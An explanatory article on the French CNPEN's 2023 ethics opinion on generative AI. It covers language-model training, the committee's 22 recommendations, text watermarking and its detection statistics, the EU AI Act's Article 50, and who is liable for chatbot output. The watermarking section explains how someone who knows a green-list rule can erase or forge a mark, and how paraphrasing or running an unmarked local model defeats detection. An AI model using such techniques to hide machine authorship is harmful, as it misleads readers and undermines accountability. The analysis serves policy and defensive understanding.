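# French CNPEN Opinion No. 7 on the Ethics of Generative AI (2023)

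## The committee, its opinion and its account of foundation models

Opinion No. 7 is an advisory text on the ethics of generative artificial intelligence, software that produces text, images or other content on request. A French committee on digital ethics, the Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN), adopted it on 30 June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. The opinion contains 22 recommendations, ten on design and research and twelve on governance. Most of the analysis concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots.

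### The committee and its successor

The CNPEN was created in December 2019 at the request of the prime minister, who placed it under the auspices of the CCNE, France's national ethics council for health and the life sciences. It began with 27 members from different professions, according to CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2022). Public authorities could refer a question to the committee, or it could choose one itself. A working group, sometimes with outsiders, then drafted a text for the full committee to debate at its monthly meetings (CNPEN, 2022). The committee could advise ministers, companies and lawmakers through these opinions, but it could not make rules or punish anyone for ignoring its advice.

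Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister delegate for digital affairs, asked for an opinion on generative AI on 20 February 2023. The committee published the opinion on 5 July, in what it called "record time" in the accompanying press release, CNPEN's *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023). Three members led the work as co-rapporteurs. Raja Chatila is an emeritus professor of robotics and AI ethics at Sorbonne University. Laurence Devillers holds a research chair on emotional interaction between people and machines, according to CNPEN. Alexei Grinbaum is a philosopher and physicist at the CEA, a public research organisation.

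The annex to CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), the English version of the opinion, lists seven people the group heard. Three came from the state: the national coordinator for AI, a magistrate working on AI at the economy ministry, and the ambassador for digital issues. Two worked for Google. The others were a co-founder of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, and a director of GENCI, the public agency for high-performance computing. The magistrate is also listed as a contributor to the text. The list includes no one from OpenAI and no teacher, publisher or data protection authority, although the committee made recommendations on schools, copyright and personal data.

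The pilot period ended in 2024. Decree no. 2024-463 of 23 May created a permanent body, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN), as CCNEN's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024) announced. President Macron named Claude Kirchner to lead it in February 2025, according to CCNEN's *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025). Kirchner had directed the CNPEN and belonged to the working group on Opinion No. 7. The Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination* (2025) appointed the other members, more than a year after the committee was created. CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025) lists the twenty members and their posts. Six of them had sat on the CNPEN, including Chatila and Grinbaum. Devillers is not on the list.

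The new committee is also consultative, and the CCNE manages its administration and budget. On 7 April 2026, the two bodies issued a joint opinion on brain-computer interfaces and related devices, presented in CCNE and CCNEN's *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026). The CCNEN numbered it 010, continuing the count from the CNPEN's nine opinions.

### Models, systems and training

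The committee borrows the term "foundation model" from Stanford University. It means a large, deep neural network trained on a great deal of unlabelled data. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training consists of setting them. Such a model is a foundation because developers can adapt it to a new task with little additional data. Large language models are the foundation models that learn from text.

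A generative AI system is a product built on a foundation model. It takes a request, or prompt, and returns new content that resembles the training data without copying it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on models including GPT-4, and Google's Bard was a system that ran on PaLM. Not every foundation model suits such a system. CamemBERT, which the committee cites as a French foundation model, fills in missing words and would not be used to run a chatbot. The committee later uses the distinction between model and system to divide legal responsibility between the company that supplies a model and the one that deploys an application. A translator's note points out that EU lawmakers afterwards replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model".

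Training begins with cutting text into tokens, strings of characters that may be whole words or fragments. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Here the committee, citing the linguist J. R. Firth, relies on the distributional hypothesis that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. During training, tokens that appear in similar contexts acquire vectors that are close together, so the distance between two vectors roughly measures how related the tokens are.

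The transformer, a network design from 2017, adds a calculation called attention. For each token, it computes a weight for every other token in view and combines their vectors in proportion to those weights. In "the river burst its bank", the representation of "bank" can include information from "river", which distinguishes it from a bank that lends money.

GPT-type models are then trained on a single task, predicting the next token from the ones before it. The training program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. It minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the corpus, where xₜ is the token at position t. BERT-type models, including CamemBERT, instead predict missing tokens from the text on both sides.

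After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not necessarily answer questions well. Developers therefore train it further on specific examples and then use reinforcement learning with human feedback. Usually, annotators compare several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores higher. The committee objects that this process is neither transparent nor verified. Annotators follow the company's instructions, are often badly paid and may not share the users' cultural references, so the values that end up in a chatbot are those of particular people.

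The choice of training texts has a similar effect. A public-private consortium trained the BLOOM model on the French supercomputer Jean Zay, using 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human and 13 programming languages. English made up 30% of the text and French 12.9%, a split the committee calls quite uneven. It adds that training corpora often contain at least ten times as much English as French or other languages. Training on many languages can help those with few written resources, because the model applies patterns it learned from the others. But English habits of thought may also influence its answers in a language such as Swahili. In recommendation C9, the committee therefore asks designers to respect linguistic diversity, though it sets no quota, and asks researchers to study the influence of the dominant language and compare multilingual with monolingual models.

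When a trained model writes, it gives each possible next token a score z and converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls the conversion: p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the first comes up 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. In C10 the committee asks designers to let users adjust the temperature according to the accuracy they want. This advice is shaky because a low temperature makes output more predictable, so if the most likely continuation is false, the user will get it more often. C10 also recommends showing users how much of the conversation the model takes into account, which is a sounder idea. By the committee's figures, this ranged in 2023 from 8,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 to 100,000 for Anthropic's Claude.

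### Correlation and meaning

The committee concludes from this account that any meaning a reader finds in a language model's output is the reader's own projection, and much of its ethics rests on this premise. The model computes with numbers that encode which tokens tend to occur together. The committee holds that meaning requires an interpretation in the real world, which only humans have. The system cannot assess whether a sentence is true or be held responsible for it, so responsibility has to fall on people.

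The example is a conversation with LaMDA, a Google language model, which the committee took from a 2022 paper by Thoppilan and colleagues. A user asks when Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon. LaMDA's reply is correct: Gagarin was the first man in space, in 1961, and there is no evidence that he ever landed on the moon. The user repeats the question and gets the same correction. The user then asks what the point is of going to space without going to the moon, and LaMDA's reply mentions that one can collect things there. When the user asks what Gagarin collected, LaMDA's answer is that he brought back samples of moon rock.

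This exchange is an excellent illustration of fluent error, since the last answer contradicts the first two and nothing in the tone reveals the mistake. It is weaker as proof that the model handles no meaning, because people contradict themselves too, and because the same system had twice rejected a false assumption, which someone who believes machines understand could cite just as well.

The main dispute is over how much a system can learn about the world from text alone. In a relevant 2022 experiment, *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the network, although its training data included no boards, and when they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. By learning correlations between tokens, the network had learned to model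 what produced them. A defender of the committee can fairly reply that an Othello board is a closed world of 64 squares, and that tracking it is still far from knowing what a game is. But that defender would be conceding that "correlations" covers more than the committee's wording suggests. Training has also changed since 2023. Developers now reward models for code that runs and for mathematical answers that a program can check, which ties the output to something outside the text.

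The ethical conclusion does not depend on whether models represent much of the world. Someone who thinks they do can still hold that a company, and not its chatbot, must answer for false medical advice.

In recommendation C3, the committee asks designers to prefer good sources, chosen by explicit criteria, and to consider their reasons for using synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. In the body of the opinion, it goes further and calls for less synthetic data. Better sources help, but they would probably not have prevented the moon rocks error. The committee attributes such errors to a model linking tokens that have little to do with each other, and that can happen even with a corpus without errors. Recommendation C4 concerns hyperparameters, the settings that designers choose, such as the number of layers or the length of the token vectors. The committee wants research on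 how these choices affect a model's behaviour and, through it, people.

### The technical claims

C4 would be more convincing if the committee's example were correct. The committee gives the length of GPT-3.5's vectors as 512. The French original, CNPEN's *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), has the same figure, so the translator did not introduce the error. 512 is the vector length of the base model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper by Vaswani and colleagues that introduced the transformer. OpenAI published a length of 12,288 for the largest GPT-3 model. It has never published one for GPT-3.5, but in 2024 Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta used the outputs of OpenAI's API to work out a value of about 4,096 for one version.

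The committee makes a more serious mistake when it states that a transformer learns regularities between tokens "without being influenced by their order". The mistake has a recognisable origin in the attention mechanism, which adds up weighted vectors. A sum is the same in any order, so a bare attention layer that looks at the whole sentence could not tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Vaswani and colleagues solved this problem in the paper that introduced the transformer by adding to each token's vector a second vector that encodes its position. Later models use other methods for the same purpose. The committee's next sentences also contradict the claim, because predicting the next token from the preceding ones presupposes an order.

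On data protection, the committee writes that a transformer, because it uses attention, cannot technically forget what it has learned. One person's data is hard to remove because training spreads the influence of each document over parameters that also serve everything else, which has little to do with attention. A company can always retrain the model without the data, though this is very expensive. Other methods need far less computing. A few months after the opinion, Eldan and Russinovich, in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), used about one hour of computing on a graphics processor to make a Llama 2 model lose most of its ability to reproduce or discuss the novels. Such forgetting is often shallow. Łucki and colleagues showed in 2024 that further training on ten unrelated examples could bring back most of the abilities that one such method had supposedly removed. The committee was right that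 the right to erasure fits these models badly, but wrong to claim that they cannot forget.

Its doubt about size holds up better. The committee thought it uncertain that models larger than those of 2023 would perform better, and pointed to PaLM 2, which Google had built with fewer parameters than PaLM. It could have cited stronger evidence. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had trained a model with 70 billion parameters that beat one with 280 billion on the same computing budget, because they gave the smaller model far more text. Parameter counts alone are a poor guide. But anyone who read the passage as a forecast of a plateau was misled, since models have improved enormously since then through more computing power, better data and new training methods. Companies rarely publish parameter counts now, so outsiders cannot say how much of the gain came from size. (The English version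 puts GPT-4 at an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters; the translator or an editor added that figure, which the French text lacks.)

The description of general AI, a machine equal or superior to human intelligence, as an "unattainable" horizon has held up worst. The committee offered no argument or evidence for the word. AI systems now settle famous open problems in mathematics and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their abilities remain uneven, and people disagree about what would count as general intelligence, so whether and when it will arrive remains open. The committee also said that company leaders who talk of salvation and apocalypse draw attention away from present problems and strengthen their own position in debates on regulation, a criticism one can accept while still expecting general AI.

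None of these errors invalidates a recommendation, but the one about forgetting could discourage a regulator from asking for something companies can partly do.

### The recommendations

| Subject | Number | What the committee asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Method of design | C1, C2 | Look for ethical tensions in each technical choice; keep limits on models proportionate to proven risks |
| Data and settings | C3, C4, C10 | Use good sources; study hyperparameters; let users adjust the system |
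| Languages | C9 | Respect linguistic and cultural diversity; study the dominance of English |
| Tests | C5, C8 | Measure bias; study unexpected behaviour before release; publish the results |
| Telling machine from human | C6, C7, G4 | Watermark output and make this a legal duty; discourage users from seeing a person in the machine |
| Research and adoption | G1, G2, G3 | Found a sovereign research and training centre; adopt with caution; share good and bad practice |
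| Education | G5 | Study the effects on teaching and on learners' development first |
| Open models | G6 | Tie open release to awareness of misuse, with explicit criteria |
| Legal status and responsibility | G7, G8 | Treat marketed models and generative systems as high-risk; hold providers and deployers accountable |
| Personal data | G9, G10 | Issue European guidelines on AI and data protection; regulate the reuse of conversations |
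| Copyright | G11 | Examine whether the law needs to change |
| Environment | G12 | Develop a measure of the footprint; demand openness from designers |

Readers may have trouble finding a recommendation by number because the labels are inconsistent. The English version mostly keeps the letter C, for *conception* (French for design), but uses "D" in the introduction and in the text of G4, where "D6" means C6. The press release misnumbers four governance recommendations. It lists open access as G5 instead of G6, the watermark duty as G10 instead of G4, education as G4 instead of G5, and the reuse of conversations as G8 instead of G10.

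In the press release, CNPEN also makes the misleading claim that conversations matter because everyone who types a prompt adds to the machine's knowledge. A prompt does not change the model that answers it, but the company may store the conversation and use it to train a later version. G10 calls for legal rules on this practice.

In G1, the committee called for a centre that would do research and train people. The CCNEN is not a direct counterpart, since it issues opinions and organises debate. The committee opposed a ban in education and wanted schools to adopt the new tools, but only after studies of their effects. The education ministry set an age threshold in its June 2025 framework, which allows supervised use in class from the *quatrième*, when pupils are about 13.

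G9 arose from investigations by Italian and German authorities, which questioned, among other things, companies' legal basis for collecting personal data for training. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, addressed some of these issues in an opinion on when a model counts as anonymous and when developers may rely on legitimate interest.

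An exception in the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for data unless the rights holder objects. The committee doubted that this opt-out was enough, because lawmakers wrote it before they could foresee machines that produce new texts from old ones. The EU's AI Act left the exception in place. Since August 2025, it has required providers of new general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting objections and to publish a summary of their training content.

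The committee wanted a measure of environmental impact that would cover manufacturing data centres and equipment, training the model and answering each additional query. In June 2024, AFNOR, the French standards body, published a reference method for assessing and reducing the environmental impact of AI.

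## Marking text written by machines

In recommendation C6, CNPEN asks designers of foundation models to adopt a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise machine-made text. The watermark is meant to help users tell a model's output from human writing "as much as reasonably possible". In G4, the committee asks lawmakers to make it compulsory.

### The argument

The committee's reasoning runs as follows:

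1. Readers must not mistake a machine's text for a human author's.
2. When a text does harm, people can trace the harm to someone answerable only if they know the text's origin.
3. A watermark can preserve that knowledge.
4. The law should therefore require watermarks.

The committee treats confusion between machine-written and human-written text as a serious ethical problem because a language model, unlike a human author, cannot be responsible for what it writes. The committee's examples are false press articles, mass disinformation and dissertations that students did not write.

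The claim about tracing harm is too strong, because knowing the origin of a text helps to find who is responsible but is rarely enough. A newspaper is responsible for what it prints whether or not anyone knows that a machine wrote it. A watermark also identifies at most the model, so a watermark in a fraudulent email points to the company that made the model and not to the person who typed the prompt. For instance, the watermark in text from the chatbot Claude contains no information about the user, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

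Most of the argument comes from *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2022), a short paper co-written by one of the opinion's three co-rapporteurs. Two months before ChatGPT appeared, the paper proposed marking any "sufficiently long" machine text. The committee cites it in a footnote and reuses several of its phrases, including "sufficiently long". The paper retells a medieval legend in which the prophet Jeremiah builds a golem, an artificial man. The golem warns that people will no longer know whether God or Jeremiah made the man they meet in the street, and advises Jeremiah to unmake him. Grinbaum and Adomaitis feared that the public might likewise abandon language models if it could not tell their output from human writing.

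Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed a letter code as a watermark. A system might place the letters G, P and T at intervals of 256 characters, where an attentive reader could find them with a little effort. They objected to marks that need a secret key because only insiders can read them. However, a letter code is fragile, since adding or deleting one word shifts every letter after it. They called marking a minimum and not a panacea, and accepted that it would not stop chatbots from manipulating emotions or spreading false news. They also observed that people project feelings onto a machine even when they know it is one, so a mark does little to prevent this.

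### How a watermark works

The committee also cites a method that became a standard reference for researchers. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, hid the mark in the choice of tokens. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It turns the preceding token into a number and uses that number to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, containing a share g of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
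3. The program adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities as usual and draws the next token.

With δ = 2, if a green and a red synonym were equally likely before, the program picks the green one 88% of the time. If the model gave a red token a 99.9% probability, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the program still picks that token more than 99% of the time. The mark therefore mostly affects choices that make little difference to the reader.

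A detector does not need the model. It needs the rule for making the lists, with which it recomputes each list from the preceding token and counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without knowing the rule should hit green in about a share g of cases. For G green tokens out of T, the test score is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g)).

Suppose that g is 0.5 and a text of 200 tokens contains 140 green ones. An unmarked text would have 100 on average, so z = 40 / √50, or about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which in theory wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. A text of 20 tokens with 14 green ones has the same share of green, but z is only 4 / √5, or about 1.8. Roughly one unmarked text in twenty would have at least that many green tokens by chance. At 70% green, z equals 0.4 × √T, so a text needs more than 100 tokens to pass the threshold. This is why the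 committee limits the duty to texts that are long enough.

The opinion also says that the texts should be "elaborate", and the experiments support this condition. With 200-token passages from a small model, Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted an average of 159.5 green tokens per passage and detected 98.4% of the passages. They mostly missed passages where the model had little choice of words, often because it was reciting memorised text. When the passages were ranked by how much choice the model had, the detector caught all of those in the top three quarters. Computer code and well-known quotations are hard to mark because they also leave the model little choice.

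The false alarm rate of 3 in 100,000 is uncertain because it assumes that the scores of unmarked text follow a normal curve. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that detection with a plain z-score produces more false positives than expected. In *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026), which tests a faster way to draw the green list, the scores of 4,000 unmarked passages also departed from the curve, by 5 to 7 percentage points at the widest gap. Repetition is one cause of false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article gains a green token each time it repeats the name, unless the detector counts the pair only once. Imitation may be another cause. *Watermarking Needs Input Repetition Masking* (2025) warns that decisions about a text's origin must allow for mimicry, since writers adapt to the language they read. Anyone who wants to use such a score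 against a student should first measure the false alarm rate on human-written essays.

The marks now in commercial use differ somewhat from the green list. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. In SynthID-Text, a secret key and the preceding words determine the random choice between candidate tokens, so the method favors no fixed set of tokens. Google DeepMind showed marked text to some users of its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in their ratings.

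### Robust marks and shared detectors

The committee says a watermark should be robust, so that attackers cannot erase it, and interoperable, so that verification software can find it whichever company made the model. It admits that these demands are hard to reconcile and leaves the balance between them to research.

Each green list covers one model's vocabulary, and another company's software would split the same sentence into different tokens. To check everyone's text, a detector would therefore need every company's vocabulary and rule. But if companies publish their rules, attackers can see which tokens to replace. Suppose a marked text has 1,000 tokens, 800 of them green, and an attacker changes 200. If the attacker doesn't know the rule, each change randomises the changed token and the one after it, which leaves about 680 green tokens and a z-score of 11. An attacker who knows the rule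 can choose words that make both tokens red. This removes the mark by leaving about 480 green tokens, fewer than expected by chance, though the forced word choices would probably damage the text. Knowing the rule would also let someone forge a mark on human-written text.

Under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to the marking rules in the AI Act, companies can get around the problem by sharing access to their detectors instead of the secret rules. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), companies that have signed the code must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can route queries through a standard interface, embed a readable "signpost" that names the right detector, run a common detector as a consortium, or find an equivalent solution.

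This is a sensible compromise, but it moves away from C6, in which the committee wanted users themselves to be able to tell the difference. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, detection of Claude's text mark is still in private preview in December 2026, for regulators, media, researchers, educational organisations and some others. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency". Grinbaum and Adomaitis had made much the same complaint about secret keys.

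### The objection that detection must fail

Sadasivan and colleagues argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that detection becomes harder as models write more like people, until even the best possible detector is barely better than random guessing. They also argued that paraphrasing can defeat detectors, including watermark detectors.

Their limit depends on the total variation distance, TV, which measures how far the probabilities of machine texts differ from those of human texts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. As *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) explains, the best detector's chance of ranking a random machine text above a random human one is at most

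1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The limit is 87.5% at a total variation (TV) distance of 0.5, but only 59.5% at 0.1. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) restates this limit as a minimum error rate of (1 − TV)/2, which is 45% at a distance of 0.1.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in 2023 that small differences add up, so a detector can almost always succeed with a longer text or more samples. This helps an investigator who can observe a social media bot many times, but *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that it may not help a teacher with a single essay.

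The mathematical limit counts more against detectors that rely on style than against watermarks. A watermark adds a difference that anyone with the key can measure, however human the prose sounds. Paraphrasing is a greater threat to watermarks, because a second model that doesn't add one can replace nearly every token.

The committee cites the objection in a footnote and answers it in one sentence. It concedes that no one can absolutely guarantee that watermarks work, but says introducing them is still "a necessary regulatory step". This is a fair reply to those who demand perfection. A mark catches people who paste a chatbot's text without trying to hide it, and the law often requires safeguards that a determined person can defeat. But it is a poor answer for mass disinformation, one of the committee's own examples, since an organised campaign can paraphrase its output or use an unmarked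 model. The committee also overlooks the risk that readers who expect machine text to carry a mark may trust unmarked text more than it deserves.

### Article 50 of the AI Act

The EU has since adopted a duty similar to G4. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to add a hidden mark and deployers to add a visible label. The table follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) and uses the amended dates.

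| | Machine-readable mark, Article 50(2) | Visible label, Article 50(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The provider of the system | The deployer |
| Content | Audio, images, video and text | Deepfakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest |
| Who can notice it | Someone with the right detector | Anyone who sees the content |
| Main exceptions | Standard editing, or no substantial change to what the user put in | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |
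| In force | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | 2 August 2026 |

Article 50(1) adds that providers must ensure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious. The committee wanted users not to be confused, and this requirement helps with that more than a hidden mark does.

The exception for reviewed text also fits the committee's reasoning better than a universal label would. If a newspaper's editor checks a machine-written article and takes responsibility for it, readers have someone to hold to account. The newspaper then need not label the article, but the provider must still include its hidden mark.

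G4 specifies watermarks, while Article 50(2) allows any technique whose marks are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, concluded that no single technique yet meets all four criteria. The code of practice therefore generally calls for both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark.

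The European Commission published the final code on 10 June 2026, after two drafts. According to its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, the code is voluntary and will be reviewed at least every two years. In July, the Commission and the AI Board judged the code adequate for showing compliance, though authorities can still investigate companies that have signed it. According to Anthropic, the code has around 190 signatories.

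The European Commission's guidelines are not binding either. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that the Commission approved their content on 20 July and postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. The official page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now offers the other language versions and describes the guidelines as adopted.

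The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation that amends the AI Act, delayed only one of the duties in Article 50, the duty to add a hidden mark, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August. That grace period ended on 2 December 2026, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Providers that fail to mark their output now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

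### Four hard cases

A student writes an essay of 1,000 tokens and asks a model to improve it. Suppose the model uses a green list and 80% of the tokens it chooses are green. If it replaces 100 tokens, the essay will have about 530 green tokens and a z of 1.9, well below the threshold. If it rewrites half the essay, there will be about 650 green tokens and z will be 9.5. The law similarly exempts standard editing, such as correcting grammar or making small changes of style, but requires a mark for a substantive rewrite.

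However, the detector cannot identify who had the ideas. Anthropic concedes that its mark does not distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) raised the same problem for press releases that people draft and Claude only cleans up. C6 has only two categories, model output and human production, and this essay belongs to both. The AI Act does not require the student to label it, because the Commission treats homework as personal use. The school therefore has to set its own rule, and a high score should at most lead to a conversation with the student.

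When an author writes an article in French and a model translates it into English, the provider need not mark the result, according to Faegre Drinker, because the final guidelines class translation as standard editing. Claude marks it anyway, because the model chooses every word. The committee's argument supports both positions. The author answers for the article's claims, but may not read English well enough to notice an error the model introduced. Translation can also remove a mark. If a system that doesn't mark its output translates a marked English text into French, the original tokens disappear, and the new provider can rely on the exemption.

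A 40-token reply with 32 green tokens has a z-score of 3.8, just below the threshold. The code exempts plain text under 200 tokens, about 150 words. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. The exemption is technically reasonable, but even a two-line answer can give someone the wrong dose of a medicine. The person who asked the chatbot knows that a machine replied, but if they forward the answer to a relative, the relative has no mark to check.

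Downloadable models are the most difficult case for C6, which addresses the designers of foundation models. A green-list watermark comes from the program that picks tokens, not from the model's weights (the parameters that people download), so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete the watermarking step. In 2023 Gu and colleagues trained models to produce a watermark from the weights themselves, but found that further training on ordinary text could remove it.

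The AI Act instead places the duty on providers of AI systems. A company that offers a chatbot built on an open model must mark its output, even if it releases the chatbot under an open-source licence. Someone who publishes only the model has no such duty, although the European Commission encourages them to build in marking. This is easier to enforce than C6 because it targets companies that control the program. It does not address people who run an unmarked model at home to produce disinformation, and no watermark rule is likely to stop them.

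## Who is responsible, and what must be tested

The committee holds that a machine can never be responsible for the text it generates. People must therefore answer for that text, even when readers know a machine wrote it, and the committee asks those people to test their models before and after release.

### Why the machine cannot answer

The argument in CNPEN's opinion runs as follows:

1. Only someone who means what they say can answer for it.
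2. A language model computes with numbers and means nothing by its output.
3. It is therefore not a moral agent, and the law does not treat it as a person.
4. People who hold it responsible are projecting a human quality onto it, so the responsibility belongs to humans.

The conclusion does not depend on the disputed premise about meaning. A company has no mind either, but it is a legal person because lawmakers found it useful to let companies own property and appear in court. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a similar status, "electronic persons", for the most autonomous robots. The better objection to that idea is that a chatbot owns nothing with which to compensate a victim, and making it liable would mainly protect the company that built it. An animal cannot be held responsible either, and French law already makes its owner, or whoever is using it, pay for the damage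 it does.

### Three projections

The committee names three things that people project onto a language model:

- **Knowledge.** The model seems to know a great deal, and users believe that it does.
- **Emotion.** Its text gives the impression of feelings or moods, even to users who know it is a program.
- **Moral qualities.** Users find it kind, caring or preachy, and may end up holding it responsible.

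The committee calls all of these illusions, but some are more mistaken than others. A patient who trusts a medical chatbot because it has usually been right is relying on its track record, much as one relies on a thermometer. This is risky because the chatbot's wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones. The patient has no similar evidence that the chatbot cares about them. Blaming the chatbot damages accountability the most, because it excuses the company.

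In C7, the committee asks model suppliers to reduce these projections with "specific control and filtering mechanisms" and to warn users about them. The recommendation goes back to the committee's Opinion No. 3, *Ethical issues of conversational agents* (2021), written when most chatbots still followed scripts. The committee consulted the public before issuing that opinion and received 96 contributions, according to *Conversational agents*, an overview of the opinion. Some contributors came close to treating a chatbot as a person, while others saw it as a harmless tool.

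Opinion No. 7 keeps the committee's earlier claims that a machine is not a moral agent and that people must share the responsibility case by case. But in 2021 the committee asked the manufacturer, meaning whoever releases the chatbot, to "limit its personification", whereas Opinion No. 7 asks the model's supplier to filter that personification. This is a step backwards, since the manufacturer chooses the chatbot's name, voice and character, which the model's supplier may never see.

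The warning to users is also a weak remedy because, as the committee wrote in 2021, some people become emotionally involved with a chatbot even though they know what it is. Still, C7 goes further than the AI Act's disclosure rule for chatbots, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Wery (2026) in *Intelligence artificielle*. Under C7, suppliers should tell users that they tend to see a person in the machine.

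C7 is also hard to combine with C2, in which the committee tells designers to keep limits on models proportionate to "proven risks" and not to alter the language more than necessary, "in particular for regulatory or ideological reasons". For example, a chatbot might begin its reply to a frightened patient with "I understand how worrying this is." A designer following C7 might filter that sentence out because there is nobody behind it who understands, while one following C2 could keep it because it comforts the patient and nobody has proved it harmful. Research has not settled which choice is right. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026), which covers 22 studies, treats it as an open question whether humanlike chatbots might be an opportunity for society.

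The 2021 opinion offers a solution that the committee did not repeat in 2023. The committee advised setting limits on humanlike chatbots for each application, rather than leaving them unrestricted or eliminating them at all costs. For example, it found a chatbot's use of "I" troubling but thought a general ban on the word would be just as problematic. It also wanted medical chatbots to leave no doubt that they are not doctors. Under this approach, the chatbot could keep its sympathetic sentence but could never write "as your doctor".

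### Who answers for a clinic's chatbot

G8 assigns legal responsibility for foundation models and generative AI systems to the providers of the models and the deployers of specific applications built on them. Moral responsibility "extends to" the designers of the models and the developers of the systems. The CNPEN does not explain what moral responsibility requires of someone with no legal duty. The CNRS Ethics Committee (2024), part of France's national research organisation, described the work of the CNPEN and other bodies as emphasising the legal and moral responsibility of those who design such tools. G8 is narrower, because it gives designers legal responsibility only if they are also providers or deployers.

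Suppose a clinic puts a chatbot on its website. A software firm built the chatbot on another company's model. A patient with kidney disease asks what to take for back pain, and the chatbot recommends ibuprofen, which can injure weakened kidneys. The patient follows the advice and ends up in hospital.

The model company is legally responsible under G8, as the provider. Whether the clinic or the software firm is also legally responsible depends on what "deployer" means, and either reading leaves out someone who could have prevented the harm. In the AI Act, the deployer is the organisation that uses a system in its own activity, which here is the clinic. The software firm would then have only a moral responsibility, although it wrote the chatbot's instructions and may have forgotten to make it ask about kidney disease. If the deployer is instead the firm that brings the application to market,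 G8 doesn't cover the clinic, which chose to offer the chatbot to patients.

G8 does not mention the user either. Yet in section 3.4, the committee divides responsibility between the user and everyone in the product's value chain, according to the technical aspects and each party's involvement. In section 3.2, it adds that users may be liable for decisions a machine influenced, depending on the terms of use and the level of risk. It is unclear whether the user would be the patient or, say, a nurse who passes the advice on.

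The committee gives no rule for dividing the responsibility. The patient should bear part of it if the chatbot asked about kidney disease and the patient lied, but did nothing wrong if the chatbot never asked. In 2021 the committee had at least set a minimum, saying that users could share responsibility for malicious or inappropriate use but that "both developers and manufacturers carry responsibility in all cases". That sentence would have improved G8. So would the 2021 recommendation that manufacturers consider audit mechanisms for chatbots at work, since a record of the conversation would show whether the chatbot had asked.

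### The two liability directives

When the committee wrote its opinion, EU lawmakers were discussing two directives to help victims obtain compensation. The committee expected them to strengthen users' protection considerably, but only one became law.

The European Parliament and the Council adopted *Directive (UE) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, on 23 October 2024. The directive treats software as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company counts as the manufacturer of an AI agent if it develops the agent or sells it under its own brand, and that no contract clause can protect the company against the victim's claim.

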